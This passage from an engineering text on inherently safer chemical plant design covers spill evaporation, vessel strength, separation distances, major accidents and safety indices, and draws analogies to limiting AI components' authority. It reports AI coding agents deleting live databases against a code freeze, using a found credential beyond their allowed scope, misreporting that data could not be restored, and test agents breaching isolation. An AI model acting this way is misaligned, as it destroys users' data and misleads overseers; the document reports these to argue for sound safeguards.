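A plant can also run a process below the liquid's boiling point, so that a spill evaporates more slowly. EPA's example is a spill of 20,000 pounds of acrylonitrile, a poisonous liquid used to make plastics. The pool gives off 307 pounds of vapor a minute at 25°C and 1,880 near its boiling point. In a built-up area, EPA estimates that harmful vapor could spread 2.9 miles from the cool spill and 8.7 miles from the hot one. Two other models give only 1.3 and 1.0 miles for the cool spill.

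The choice of heat source can keep a process from getting too hot. Steam at a given pressure condenses at a fixed temperature, so a vessel heated only by that steam cannot get hotter than the steam, however long the valve stays open. AIChE recommends choosing the heat source for a distillation column so that it cannot overpressure the column even if the cooling fails. But the limit depends on the steam pressure, which other equipment has to control.

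### Stronger vessels

Simplifying a plant means removing equipment and choices that can go wrong. One way is to build a reactor vessel strong enough to withstand a runaway reaction without venting. In a runaway, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the pressure climbs until the ingredients run out. The usual protection is a relief device, which opens and lets the contents out. The plant then also needs a catch tank, a scrubber or a flare to handle the contents, and each of these can fail.

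The alternative is a reactor that can hold the highest pressure the reaction can reach. Chemists estimate that pressure by letting a small sample run out of control in a sealed test cell. For a cylinder with fairly thin walls, the thickness required is

t = P × r / S

where P is the pressure, r is the radius and S is the stress the steel can safely bear. With a radius of one metre and a safe stress of 140 megapascals, a pressure of 10 bar requires a wall about 7 mm thick. If a runaway reaction could reach 40 bar, the wall would have to be about 29 mm thick. The plant pays for four times as much steel, and it no longer needs relief equipment for that accident.

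The calculation covers only the reaction the chemists tested. A double dose of catalyst might produce a higher pressure, and an outside fire can weaken the steel, so the vessel may still need a relief valve. If a reactor cannot be made strong enough, AIChE suggests piping the escaping contents to a separate pressure vessel.

### Parts that fit only one way

AIChE describes a plant where workers refitted important relief valves backward after maintenance because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that each valve fit only the right way round.

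Training and warning signs are weaker remedies than a design change. *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* (*Chemical Processing*, 2015), by two ExxonMobil engineers, describes a 2,300-volt switch that had to be locked off before anyone repaired the pump it served. The lock belonged on a small tab, but operators kept hanging it on the handle of the cabinet door, where it did not stop anyone from turning the power back on. The plant tried training, then a sign at the right place, then a sign at the wrong one. It finally sawed the hasp off the door handle, which left only one place for the lock.

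Unneeded valves and bypasses create a similar problem. A bypass is a pipe that carries material around a piece of equipment so that workers can repair it. If someone leaves the bypass open afterwards, the material keeps flowing around the equipment. Ten hand valves that can each be open or closed allow 2^10, or 1,024, arrangements. Removing four valves leaves 64, which an engineer could check one by one.

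Simpler safeguards are also easier to test. Control Global's *Exploit inherent safety first* compares two ways to shut off flammable gas when a pipe breaks inside a building. Gas sensors can signal an automatic valve to close, but a sensor may clog or drift, and the circuit, the power supply or the valve may fail. An excess-flow valve is a single mechanical device that closes when gas rushes through it too fast, which makes it much easier to test. Control Global's claim that only one thing can go wrong with this valve is too generous, because a slow leak would not trip it, although a sensor might detect the leak.

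### When the principles conflict

Minimizing can make a process harder to control. Suppose that a reaction gives off 500 kW of heat and the cooling fails. The liquid warms at a rate of

q / (m × c)

where q is the heat given off per second, m is the mass in the reactor and c is about 2 kJ per kilogram per degree for many organic liquids. Ten tonnes of liquid would take about 27 minutes to warm by 40 degrees, long enough for an operator to notice and act. If a more intense reactor did the same work with 100 kilograms, it would take 16 seconds, and only automatic equipment could respond in time. (The heat and the masses are invented.) The smaller reactor depends more on its controls, but has a hundred times less material to release if they fail.

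Simplifying also has drawbacks. AIChE notes that a pump without a shaft seal cannot leak through one, but it can overheat quickly if it runs dry or pumps against a closed valve, so it may need its own protection. Engineers also disagree about materials. AIChE suggests replacing painted carbon steel with a stainless alloy, which corrodes less, but stresses that the choice of alloy is critical. Chemical Processing warns that chlorides can crack some stainless steels in a way that is hard to detect before they fail, so carbon steel with regular inspection may be safer.

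Moderating conditions can reintroduce an old hazard. Chemical Processing reports that a new design for one sulfonic acid process greatly reduced the quantity of sulphur dioxide and kept most of it near its boiling point, so that less would evaporate from a leak. The new design did this with a refrigerant that harms the ozone layer, whereas the old design used water.

### Milder forms of authority

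An AI component's authority can take milder forms too. The invoice program from the last section could have read-only access, so that it can report which invoices match an order but cannot pay them. It could draft payments for a separate program or a member of staff to send. Or it could send payments itself after a day's delay, during which somebody could cancel them.

Read-only access helps only if the program cannot send out what it reads, as the reported leak of private GitHub repositories shows.

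Caps on amount and on rate protect against different things. The £50,000 account described earlier limits the amount, much as a small tank does. A rate cap resembles the dike around cold chlorine, because just as much could still escape, but slowly enough for someone to intervene. With both caps, the most the company can lose is

the smaller of A and r × t

where A is the cap on the amount, r is the most the program can pay per hour, and t is the number of hours before someone stops it. Suppose r is £2,000. If staff notice a fault after three hours, the loss is at most £6,000. If the fault starts at nine on Friday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, the rate cap would allow £120,000, so only the £50,000 in the account limits the loss.

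A cap can fail if there is a way around it. Chemical Processing describes a plant that reduced the pressure of a nitrogen supply to 75 psi so that operators clearing a blocked pipe could not burst a safety disc. After trying for several hours to clear a blockage, one operator joined two hoses to reach another supply at 140 psi. An AI component might likewise get around a limit of £1,000 per payment by splitting a £5,000 invoice into five payments. The cap therefore has to apply to the total over a period, and to every account, tool and copy of the program that can make payments.

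Some harms do not grow with the number of actions. One email can carry an entire customer list, so a limit of ten emails an hour would hardly reduce the damage.

### Permission modes

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has settings that give it milder forms of authority. OpenAI's documentation in 2025 described three modes for the commands Codex runs. In read-only mode, commands can read files but not change them. In workspace-write mode, they can also change files in the project folder, but they cannot reach the internet unless the user allows it. The third mode, "danger-full-access", removes the limits on file changes and internet access. A separate setting determines when Codex must ask the user for approval.

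The computer's operating system enforces the first two modes, so a forbidden command fails whatever the model outputs. That makes them stronger than a written instruction to the model not to change files. But the user can switch modes with one option when starting Codex or one line in a configuration file.

Diluting an acid is much harder to reverse than restricting an AI component to read-only access. To concentrate dilute sulphuric acid, someone has to boil off the water, which takes equipment, fuel and time. With a read-only component, an employee may grant full access for an afternoon's work and forget to withdraw it, or an attacker may change the setting.

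A separate institution can make a limit harder to remove. If a bank caps the payments from an account, neither the program nor a mistake in the company's own settings can raise the cap, provided the program's login cannot change it through the bank's website. Hardware can provide an even stronger limit. Some secure sites send data out through an optical link with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back unless somebody replaces the equipment.

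### Whether an action can be undone

Databases usually keep backups or a record of changes, so staff can often restore an entry that an AI component has altered. But restoring it does not reverse what people or other programs did in the meantime. If the invoice program replaces a supplier's bank details with a fraudster's and staff correct the entry an hour later, any payment meant for the supplier during that hour will have gone to the fraudster. The company can ask the bank to recover the money, but the fraudster may already have withdrawn it.

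Large numbers of changes are also harder to reverse than single ones. If a program wrongly alters 10,000 records while staff are updating the same database, restoring the previous night's backup would also erase the staff's work. Somebody would have to separate the program's changes from the staff's, which is only possible if the system recorded who made each change.

A more reliable method is to delay the effect on the outside world until the time for cancelling has passed. Gmail's "undo send" holds each message for a few seconds before sending it, because it cannot call back an email that has already arrived. A company could hold changes to a supplier's bank details for two days and notify the supplier at its old address. The delay helps only if someone checks during those two days, and it would be unacceptable for work such as stopping a cyberattack, where a late action is useless.

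### Fewer tools and testable behaviour

Simplifying an AI component means giving it fewer tools and connections. Some tools are dangerous only in combination, and the coding assistant described earlier had about 40 tools, which can form about 780 pairs. Removing a tool also removes every combination that includes it.

A software designer can also use the principle behind the flange that fits only one way. A program that runs on test data can have a key that the live system rejects, so a mistyped address causes an error instead of changing real records.

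Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. If a message consists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^94 possible messages. Designers can, however, restrict what the model's output can cause. Suppose the model in the invoice program may answer only "pay", "hold" or "refer to staff". Ordinary code then checks whether an order exists, whether the amount matches and whether the company has already paid. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 24, cases, and a tester can try them all. The model could still give the wrong answer, but the test would show that "pay" never leads to a payment when a check fails.

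The number of tools can also be a misleading measure of simplicity. A designer could replace 40 narrow tools with one that runs any command on the computer. The design would look simpler, but the AI component would have far more authority, and nobody could list everything the tool might do.

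## Separating units so that one failure does not spread

A plant that keeps smaller amounts of hazardous material, in milder forms, still has several hazards on one site, and an accident in one can set off the next. Engineers call this a domino effect. For example, an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 set fire to more than twenty tanks. Separating units limits how many accidents follow the first, but does not prevent the first one.

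### Heat, blast and fragments

Fire can burst an undamaged tank. The liquid inside carries heat away from the steel it touches, but the steel above the liquid has only vapour behind it, so it heats quickly and weakens. The tank can then tear open even though its relief valve is working. If the tank holds a liquefied gas such as propane, part of the liquid turns to vapour at once. Engineers call this a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion, or BLEVE. If the gas burns, it forms a fireball that heats the next tank.

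A blast can push a tank off its supports or tear the pipes connected to it. Fragments of a burst tank can pierce another tank or start a fire where they land.

Engineers decide which neighbouring units are at risk by comparing the heat or blast pressure that would reach them with a threshold. *Threshold-Based Approach* (Cozzani, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) defines these thresholds as conservative values below which a second accident is "deemed not credible". Under Italian guidance from the 1990s, heat below 12.5 kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²), about twelve times strong sunlight, should have no significant effect. A common figure for severe damage to steel tanks is 37.5 kW/m². The corresponding figure for blast is 70 kilopascals (kPa), about two-thirds of atmospheric pressure, while a conservative threshold for any structural damage is 7 kPa. *Escalation Thresholds in the Assessment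 of Domino Accidental Events* (Cozzani, Gubinelli and Salzano, 2006) revised the earlier values using newer models of how equipment fails.

The choice of threshold changes the layout a good deal. Well away from a fire, its heat weakens with the square of the distance:

I = P / (4πR²)

where I is the heat reaching each square metre, P is the heat the fire radiates and R is the distance. If a fire delivers 37.5 kW per square metre at 20 metres, it delivers 12.5 at about 35 metres. A designer who uses the stricter threshold therefore needs 15 more metres between the fire and the next tank.

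A single number also leaves out factors such as how long the fire lasts, the wall thickness, the fireproofing and the liquid level. A tank may survive a fireball that lasts twenty seconds and fail in a weaker fire that burns for an hour.

### Mexico City, 1984

Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, ran a depot for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) at San Juan Ixhuatepec, just outside Mexico City. LPG is mostly propane and butane, kept liquid under pressure. On the morning of 19 November 1984, the depot's six spherical and 48 cylindrical tanks held about 11,000 cubic metres of it.

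Shortly before 5:45, LPG began to escape from a ruptured 8-inch pipe, according to HSE's *PEMEX LPG Terminal, Mexico City, Mexico. 19th November 1984*. Operators saw the pressure fall but could not tell why. The gas escaped for five to ten minutes and formed a cloud about 200 metres long, 150 metres wide and 2 metres high before a flame ignited it. HSE places the flame at a flare stack. Pietersen, who led a Dutch team that visited the site two weeks after the disaster, thought it was probably a burner at the gas-bottling store (*Analysis of the LPG incident in San Juan Ixhuatepec, Mexico City*, 1985).

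A university seismograph 25 km away recorded nine explosions in 77 minutes. The first was probably the gas cloud. The second came 69 seconds later and was one of the two strongest. Pietersen believes it was caused by one or, more likely, two of the smaller spheres bursting, each with a capacity of 1,600 cubic metres. The blast knocked several cylinders off their supports, which released more gas into the fire, and more cylinders exploded over the following hour. Another explosion, as strong as the second, came at 6:54 and was probably the other two small spheres.

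Twelve cylinders flew up to 1,200 metres and destroyed houses where they landed. A fragment probably started a fire in a neighbouring company's car park, where almost a hundred trucks loaded with household gas cylinders burned and set off hundreds of small explosions.

About 500 people died. *Multiple LPG Storage Tank Ruptures* (Marsh, 2023) gives the official toll as 542. Five were workers at the plant. Most of the others were in houses within 300 metres of the center of the storage area, many of them asleep. There were no houses nearby when Pemex built the depot in about 1962, but by 1984 the nearest were about 130 metres from the tanks. A company can rely on distance for safety only if it owns the land or planning law keeps the land empty.

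Marsh lists inadequate spacing between the tanks among the critical factors. Concrete walls about a metre high divided the storage area into 13 compartments. Such walls are useful for holding liquid, but Marsh argues that they also let LPG vapour, which is heavier than air, collect where it could do the most harm. The ground inside them had no slope to drain a spill away from the tanks. Pietersen also suspects that the close spacing of the cylinders let the burning cloud build up enough pressure among them to open further leaks.

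### What distance buys

The cube-root rule for blast can also be read in reverse, to find how much explosive a given distance allows. For TNT on the ground, the pressure falls to 7 kPa at roughly

R = 18 × M^(1/3)

where R is in metres and M in kilograms. One tonne requires a distance of 180 metres, and eight tonnes require 360, so doubling the distance does as much as cutting the mass eightfold.

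Pietersen's calculations for bursting LPG tanks nearly follow the cube-root rule. A half-full sphere holding 1,200 cubic metres of liquid would produce a pressure of 10 kPa at 300 metres. A half-full cylinder holding 135 cubic metres would produce it at 150 metres, so about a ninth of the liquid halves the distance. A second model, which counts only the expansion of the vapour already in the tank, gives 100 metres for the sphere. Under the cube-root rule, this threefold difference in distance corresponds to a 27-fold difference in mass, which is a good reason to leave a generous margin.

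The same study shows that a burst tank with about 100 cubic metres of vapour space can shift a tank that stands a few metres away. Shifting one ten metres away takes a few hundred cubic metres of vapour space.

Fragments do not follow the rule, because distance makes a hit less likely but a steel cylinder that lands on a house 1,200 metres away still destroys it. Pietersen found that the positions of the cylinders also affected where the pieces fell, so a designer can point the ends of cylinders away from other tanks and buildings, which takes no extra land.

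### Valves that divide the inventory

If ten tanks each hold 100 tonnes and are joined by open pipes, one broken pipe could in principle release all 1,000 tonnes. Closing a valve at each tank limits the loss to what is in the pipe, or to one tank if the break is on the tank's side of its valve.

At San Juan Ixhuatepec, the largest supply pipeline could bring in about 7 cubic metres of LPG a minute, besides whatever drained from the tanks. The depot had no gas detectors, and according to HSE somebody pressed the emergency shutdown button only at a late stage, when it was probably no longer of use. Marsh recommends emergency valves that operators can close remotely, but warns that they must not close too fast. Stopping a moving liquid suddenly raises the pressure by

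ΔP = ρ × c × v

where ρ is the liquid's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave in it and v is the speed of the flow. LPG weighs about 500 kg per cubic metre and carries pressure waves at about 800 metres a second. A flow of 2 metres a second that stopped at once would add about 8 bar to the pressure in the pipe, which might break it somewhere else. A valve that closes gradually avoids most of this, at the cost of a slightly larger leak.

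Unlike distance, a valve is an active safeguard that can fail to close. For maintenance, workers often remove a section of pipe or bolt a solid plate across the line so that no signal or mistaken switch can reconnect the two sides.

### Texas City, 2005

Keeping people away from a hazard is often much cheaper than keeping equipment away from it. On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled with flammable liquid while a unit was starting up. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a disposal drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

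According to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, all the deaths occurred in or around nine contractors' trailers. The nearest trailer was 121 feet (37 metres) from the unit, which contained large quantities of flammable liquids and had a long history of leaks and fires. BP had put the trailers there so that workers could get to their work sites easily, but CSB noted in an urgent recommendation that they could have done their jobs just as well from further away. No one had completed a safety assessment when BP placed the trailer in which 12 people died.

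The explosion injured people in trailers up to 480 feet from the drum and heavily damaged trailers 600 feet away. Such distances are hard to turn into a safe limit, because a vapour cloud can drift before it ignites and may explode much closer to a building than the leak was.

CSB asked the industry to set minimum safe distances for trailers. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade association that writes many of the industry's standards, responded with Recommended Practice (RP) 753. It bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, limits the number of non-essential people in portable buildings nearby, and requires a safety analysis for every occupied portable building. After seeing a draft, CSB wrote to API that trailers "rarely, if ever" need to be near hazardous areas, and raised several concerns. CSB accepted API's response in 2008. BP meanwhile adopted a policy of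 removing trailers from hazardous process areas.

Designers can build stronger walls for people who have to work close to a unit. The control room at Flixborough lacked that protection. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, moved its contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s. During an explosion there in 2018, an operator survived inside what he called "the thick wall control room". He told CSB investigators that it had been worth the money.

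### What distance costs

Spacing units farther apart means paying for more land. Six tanks in two rows of three take up half a hectare, measured between their centers, if they are 50 metres apart, and two hectares if they are 100 metres apart. The pipes between them also become twice as long, which adds a hazard. Every 100 metres of pipe 15 cm wide holds about 1.8 cubic metres of LPG, or nearly a tonne, and each additional joint is another place where it can leak.

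Spacing units further apart also slows work, because pumps have to push material further and workers have to walk further, which explains why trailers end up beside the units. Designers therefore usually combine moderate spacing with valves, drainage and fireproofing, and keep the greatest distances for the largest inventories and for places where people gather.

### Separate accounts, databases and backups

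An AI component can also set off a chain of failures. If one login reaches both the test system and the live one, a mistake during testing can damage the live system. The software equivalent of spacing units apart is to give each system its own account, network or machine, and to keep backups where a failure in the original cannot reach them.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had also kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The warnings were instructions to the model, and nothing outside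 the model enforced them.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the application was a demonstration, but the deleted data was real, and he lost about 100 hours of work. According to the same report, Replit used one database for previewing, testing and running the live application, which Lemkin had not realized.

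Replit then began giving each application two databases, one for development and one for production, the live service. Its documentation, *Development and production databases*, now describes an agent that can change the development database but can only read the live one, through a separate read-only copy. The two databases are still connected when a user publishes a new version, because Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the live one. These could include deleting a column of customer data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval before applying them. Like a valve between two tanks, this protects the live data only if the user checks what is about to pass through.

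Replit took time to extend the separation to everyone. Under its older system, copying an application could leave the copy and the original using the same database. Replit shut down those shared databases only on 8 June 2026.

### A token that crossed the boundary

In April 2026, a similar accident happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While trying to fix a credential problem in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, the agent deleted a storage volume that held the live database. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the deletion took nine seconds.

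PocketOS had a boundary between staging and production, but the agent crossed it with a token it found on the user's computer. Railway, which hosted the database, offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab writes for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token creation process did not make it obvious which kind to choose. The boundary therefore depended on which token the agent used.

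The agent later wrote a different explanation, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation a model writes after the event may not describe what led to the action, so the token is the firmer evidence.

According to Jacobs, PocketOS's founder said that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so a single command deleted both. The newest copy he could still use was three months old, and his staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but he does not say which copy Railway used.

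To check whether a backup is separate from the live data, a company can list the credentials that could delete each one. If any credential is on both lists, the two copies are not separate, even if they are in different buildings.

Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but deletions sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the same delay now applies to both. The delay does not narrow the agent's access.

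### When isolation failed in 2026

Three disclosures in the summer of 2026 concerned test environments that developers had believed were isolated. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests. In August, OpenAI reported that agents in one of its tests had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated in that test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

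These were tests of hacking ability, in which an agent is supposed to look for ways into other systems. An ordinary office program is less likely to look for a gap in its isolation. But the PocketOS agent was only trying to repair something when it used a token it had found.

### Errors that do not weaken with distance

Heat and blast weaken as they spread, so each extra metre between units makes a plant somewhat safer. In software, a password copied in London works just as well in Singapore, and a mistaken command does as much damage on the hundredth machine as on the first. A failure can spread wherever a path exists, and adding steps to the path helps only if one of them can block the failure.

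Dividing systems into groups also limits the damage. If one credential opens all 60 of a company's databases, an agent that misuses it can damage all 60. With six credentials that each open ten databases, an agent that has one of them can damage only ten. But if somebody stores the second group's credential in one of the first group's databases, the agent can reach 20. A single line of text containing a credential can connect two groups of databases, while two safely separated tank farms would become one hazard only if somebody added a pipe between them or greatly reduced the distance.

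Errors in software updates can spread in the same way, without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but computers around the world had already received it. Developers can recreate some of the effect of distance by sending an update to a few machines first and waiting. A company with 200 copies of its invoice program could update two and check a day's payments before updating the rest. This gives little protection against an error that appears only at the end of the month.

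The two chains of failures also ran at different speeds. At San Juan Ixhuatepec, the explosions continued for more than an hour, and the authorities eventually evacuated over 200,000 people. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to respond, so any safeguard that could stop it had to be in place beforehand.

### One-way links and disconnected machines

Hardware can remove a path altogether. The table compares four kinds of separation.

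| Separation | What can still get across | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account on a shared system | Anything an administrator of the system does, or anyone with a stolen password | More logins to manage |
| Separate network with a filter between | Traffic that a filtering rule allows, even by mistake | Staff have to approve each new connection |
| One-way link | Data in one direction only | No replies, so senders cannot confirm delivery |
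| Disconnected machine | Whatever people carry to or from it | No online services, and updates by hand |

The right direction for a one-way link depends on the danger. A power station can use an outward link to send its readings to an office without letting anyone there send commands back. But if an AI component has access to confidential records, an outward link would let it leak them. An inward link would let it receive new records but not send any out, provided it has no other connection.

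In most internet protocols, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats whatever went missing. Over a one-way link the receiver cannot reply, so the sender has to transmit extra data in advance. If one block in a thousand is lost and the losses are independent, sending everything twice reduces the loss to one in a million. But a fault that lasts several seconds may destroy both copies, so senders often spread the copies out in time, which delays the data.

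The larger drawback of separation is that the AI component can do less. Suppose the model that reads invoices runs on a machine with a link that only brings data in and no connection to the bank. It can show the supplier and the amount on a screen, and an employee can then type each payment into the bank's website. At two minutes each, 300 invoices a week take ten hours, which may be most of the work the company bought the program to avoid. The company could save that time by letting the machine send its answers to the payment system, but that would restore an outward path, and safety would then depend on how little that path could carry.

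A fully disconnected machine also cannot use a model that its developer offers only over the internet. The company needs a model it can run itself, which may be weaker, and the hardware to run it. A coding agent on such a machine cannot download the software libraries that most programs depend on, so staff have to bring them in on a drive, which can carry malicious software. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Most investigators think it arrived on a portable drive.

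## Scoring and requiring inherently safer design

Designers often cannot tell at a glance which of two plants is inherently safer, because a change that reduces one hazard may add another. Researchers have tried to use scores to make these comparisons, and some governments have required companies to make them, with or without a score. Timing matters because, as Lawrence (1996) observes in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes*, engineers have already fixed the reactants, intermediates and inventories by the time they finish the flowsheet, the diagram of a plant's main equipment and flows.

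### Adding up the hazards of a route

Duncan Lawrence and D. W. Edwards published the Prototype Index of Inherent Safety in 1993, and Lawrence's doctoral thesis explains how it works. The index compares chemical routes, meaning different sets of raw materials and reactions that lead to the same product. Lawrence listed nineteen properties that affect safety and kept seven that affect it strongly and that chemists know before the plant is designed. Scores start at zero because, Lawrence writes, "the safest chemical plant is an empty field", and a higher score means more danger.

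Three of the seven properties describe the conditions of a reaction: its temperature, its pressure and its yield, the share of the raw material that becomes product. A low yield costs points because the plant then has to hold more material to make the same amount. The other four describe the chemicals: quantity, toxicity, flammability, and how wide a range of mixtures with air will explode. The designer scores every chemical in a reaction but counts only the worst one. The index for a route is then

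index = sum over all steps of (temperature + pressure + yield + worst chemical)

Lawrence tested the index on six routes to methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass. The conventional route begins by making hydrogen cyanide, a deadly gas, at 1,200°C. That temperature scores 10, the modest pressure scores 1 and the 64% yield scores 4. Hydrogen cyanide scores 1 for quantity and 4 for each of the other three properties, so the first step totals 28. The five remaining steps bring the route's total to 103.

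The last column of the table is an addition to Lawrence's figures and shows what happens if the conditions count three times as much.

| Route, by main starting material | Steps | Chemicals | Conditions | Index | Index with conditions tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone and hydrogen cyanide | 6 | 58 | 45 | 103 | 193 |
| Ethylene, via propionaldehyde | 4 | 49 | 30 | 79 | 139 |
| Propylene | 4 | 39 | 28 | 67 | 123 |
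| Ethylene, via methyl propionate | 3 | 35 | 17 | 52 | 86 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 24 | 25 | 49 | 99 |
| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 91 |

### Why the weights matter

Lawrence did not weight the scores because nobody knew what the weights should be. He warned against treating equal scores for two properties as equally dangerous, but adding the scores does this by counting a point for heat the same as a point for toxicity.

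The choice of weights for chemicals and conditions can't change the order of the three worst routes, because each scores higher on both than every route with a lower total. It can change the order of the three best. The methyl propionate route has more hazardous chemicals and milder conditions than the other two, and it moves from third best to best if conditions count three times.

Even that result depends on missing data. Lawrence had no temperature, pressure or yield for the second step of the methyl propionate route, and the total counts all three as zero. If that step had scored 3 for its conditions, which is the lowest score for any other step, the tertiary butyl alcohol route would rank first again under either weighting.

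Adding scores also misses how hazards interact. Lawrence repeats an example from Kletz. In a leak, a small reactor at high pressure loses all its contents, but it holds little. A large reactor at low pressure holds a lot but loses little of it. A medium-sized reactor at medium pressure can lose more than either. Suppose (with invented scores) that the first gets 1 for quantity and 10 for pressure, the second 10 and 1, and the third 5 and 5. The third has the lowest total, even though it is the most dangerous.

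The bands are also wide. Any quantity from 0.1 to 250 tonnes scores 1, so the index barely rewards reducing the quantity, the principle that Kletz thought most promising. The index covered reactors and left out storage tanks, so it would not have counted the 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal. Even if it had, they would have scored the same as one tonne. Scores can also be ambiguous at the edge of a band. Hydrogen cyanide's workplace exposure limit, 10 parts per million, lies on the boundary between two toxicity scores, and Lawrence gives it 4 in his table and 3 in a worked example.

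### Whether the scores agree with experts

Lawrence asked eight specialists, Kletz among them, to rank the six routes. Their rankings agreed closely with one another and with the index. His improved version of the index adds storage and separation steps, estimates how many people a release could kill, and scores how likely a release is.

Another successor, the Inherent Safety Index of 1996, also scores the equipment. Hassim, Grönlund and Hurme's *Inherent EHS Considerations in Process Development* compared several indices on the same six routes. On a measure of straight-line fit to the experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect fit, the prototype reached 0.87 and the 1996 index reached 0.97. However, Athar, Shariff and colleagues' *Inherently safer process route ranking index (ISPRRI) for sustainable process design* found that existing indices still took too little account of equipment, and proposed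 another index.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison covers only six routes to one product, and Hassim and colleagues explain that the indices agree largely because they measure much the same things. They also note that the indices agree less well on the separate steps of a route. The number of steps alone predicts Lawrence's totals almost perfectly, at 0.95. If the index used the average score per step, the cyanide route would drop from most dangerous to third. Lawrence prefers the sum because each extra step brings more equipment and more intermediate chemicals, but counting the steps would have given nearly the same ranking.

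The same caution applies to Kletz's claim, which Lawrence hoped to test, that inherently safer plants are cheaper. The cyanide route was the most expensive, at 2,412 Deutschmarks a tonne in 1988 prices, including a 20% return on the investment. The methyl propionate route was the cheapest at 1,525, followed by tertiary butyl alcohol at 1,640. Across the six routes, the correlation between index and cost was 0.90. However, extra steps raise both the index and the cost, so the correlation may mostly reflect the length of the routes.

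### Scoring as a way to start a discussion

Companies also use simpler scores. In BP's *Inherently Safer Design*, Skinner (2018) describes how a team chose between three locations for new equipment at a fuel storage terminal. The team set five goals, such as keeping the equipment away from people and reducing the number of places that could leak, and scored each location from 0 to 10 on each. Location B won, but the totals were almost equal, and Skinner admits that the numbers have no scientific basis.

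He argues that the team gained more from the discussion than from the totals. A safety engineer pointed out that location A would force road tankers to park side by side, which could make a gas cloud under them explode, and recalled a 1991 accident at St Herblain in France that involved six parked trucks. The team also decided to use fewer flanges wherever the equipment went. Scoring gives people a reason to go through each hazard in turn, but a team that only compared the totals would have learned very little, because they were nearly equal.

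### How often inherent safety is used

The clearest count comes from two reviews in which Paul Amyotte and colleagues sorted the CSB's post-accident recommendations by type of safeguard. *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis* (Rayner Brown, 2020) reports that 36% of the recommendations relied on inherently safer design in the 2011 review and 19% in the 2018 review. These shares reflect how often investigators thought a more fundamental change would have helped, not how many plants made one. The fall may only mean that the later accidents were of a different kind.

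Rayner Brown also surveyed people responsible for safety in several industries, mostly in Canada. A few said their organizations explicitly considered inherent safety, but most said theirs did not. They cited cost, schedules, the difficulty of changing a running plant, a lack of knowledge, and a preference for proven designs. These reasons come from individual answers to a small qualitative survey, so they are more useful for understanding the obstacles than for estimating how common they are.

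A near miss can move a company to act, as it did at the Bayer CropScience works at Institute, West Virginia. Like the Bhopal plant, the works made and stored methyl isocyanate. An explosion there in 2008 threw debris against a methyl isocyanate tank. The tank survived, but the debris could have hit a vent pipe on its relief valve and started a leak. In 2009 Bayer announced that it would cut its stock of the chemical by about 80%. It also modified the plant, but its neighbours remained worried, and in 2011 the company announced that it would not restart production of the chemical. Rayner Brown takes this account from a 2012 report by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government. The principle of inherently safer design was well known throughout the nearly 25 years between Bhopal and the explosion, but the change came after people had seen how close the debris came to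 causing a leak.

### State and county laws

New Jersey requires companies covered by its Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act to review whether inherently safer technology is available. They may use a checklist, carry out a separate study, or include the question in their ordinary hazard analysis. Contra Costa County, an area near San Francisco with many refineries and chemical plants, has required companies to consider inherently safer design since 1998. The city of Richmond, in the same county, adopted the requirement in 2002. The two ordinances covered eight plants when Rayner Brown wrote. California went further in 2017 by requiring refineries to apply inherently safer measures "to the greatest extent feasible".

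A duty to consider inherently safer design does not ensure that a company finds the safer option. On 6 August 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, which had been under the city's ordinance for ten years. Sulphur in the crude oil had corroded the pipe's carbon steel. The escaping vapour ignited. Nineteen workers avoided serious injury, and about 15,000 residents sought medical treatment. Steel with more chromium would have resisted the corrosion, so Chevron had missed an opportunity for substitution.

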